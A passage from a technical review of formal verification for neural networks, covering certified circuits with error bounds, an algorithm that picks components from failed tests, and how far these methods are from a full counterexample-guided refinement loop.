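| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 |

The sample-based version took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits needed at most about three more components on average. Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against a range of values for the components outside them, because setting those components to zero is arbitrary.

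A proved circuit can serve as an abstraction with an error of at most δ. As with other bounds on the difference between two networks, though, it would save time only if many later queries reused it.

Another of their algorithms uses failed tests to choose which components to keep. If removing components 1 and 2 together breaks the circuit, every valid circuit must keep at least one of them. If removing 2 and 3 together also breaks it, keeping only component 2 is the smallest choice consistent with both failures. The algorithm tests that choice and collects more failures if it is wrong. This reasoning requires that adding components never breaks a valid circuit, which Hadad and colleagues prove for certain combinations of guarantees.

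### How close this comes to a full loop

None of these methods uses a spurious counterexample to select a new interpretable predicate. The algorithm that learns from failed tests is automatic, but it selects neurons or filters without regard to their meaning. It finds failures by trying small sets of components instead of analyzing a violating input. Wu and colleagues improved their understanding by hand after failed proofs. Li and colleagues' verifier uses a counterexample to choose a split, but it splits only on the sign of a neuron's input.

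Mangal and colleagues had interpretable predicates and a solver that returned violations, but each violation was a point in ResNet18's embedding space, and there may be no image that produces it. To check whether a violation is spurious, a tool would have to find an image that produces it or prove that none exists. That would require analyzing the large encoder, which the method was designed to avoid doing.
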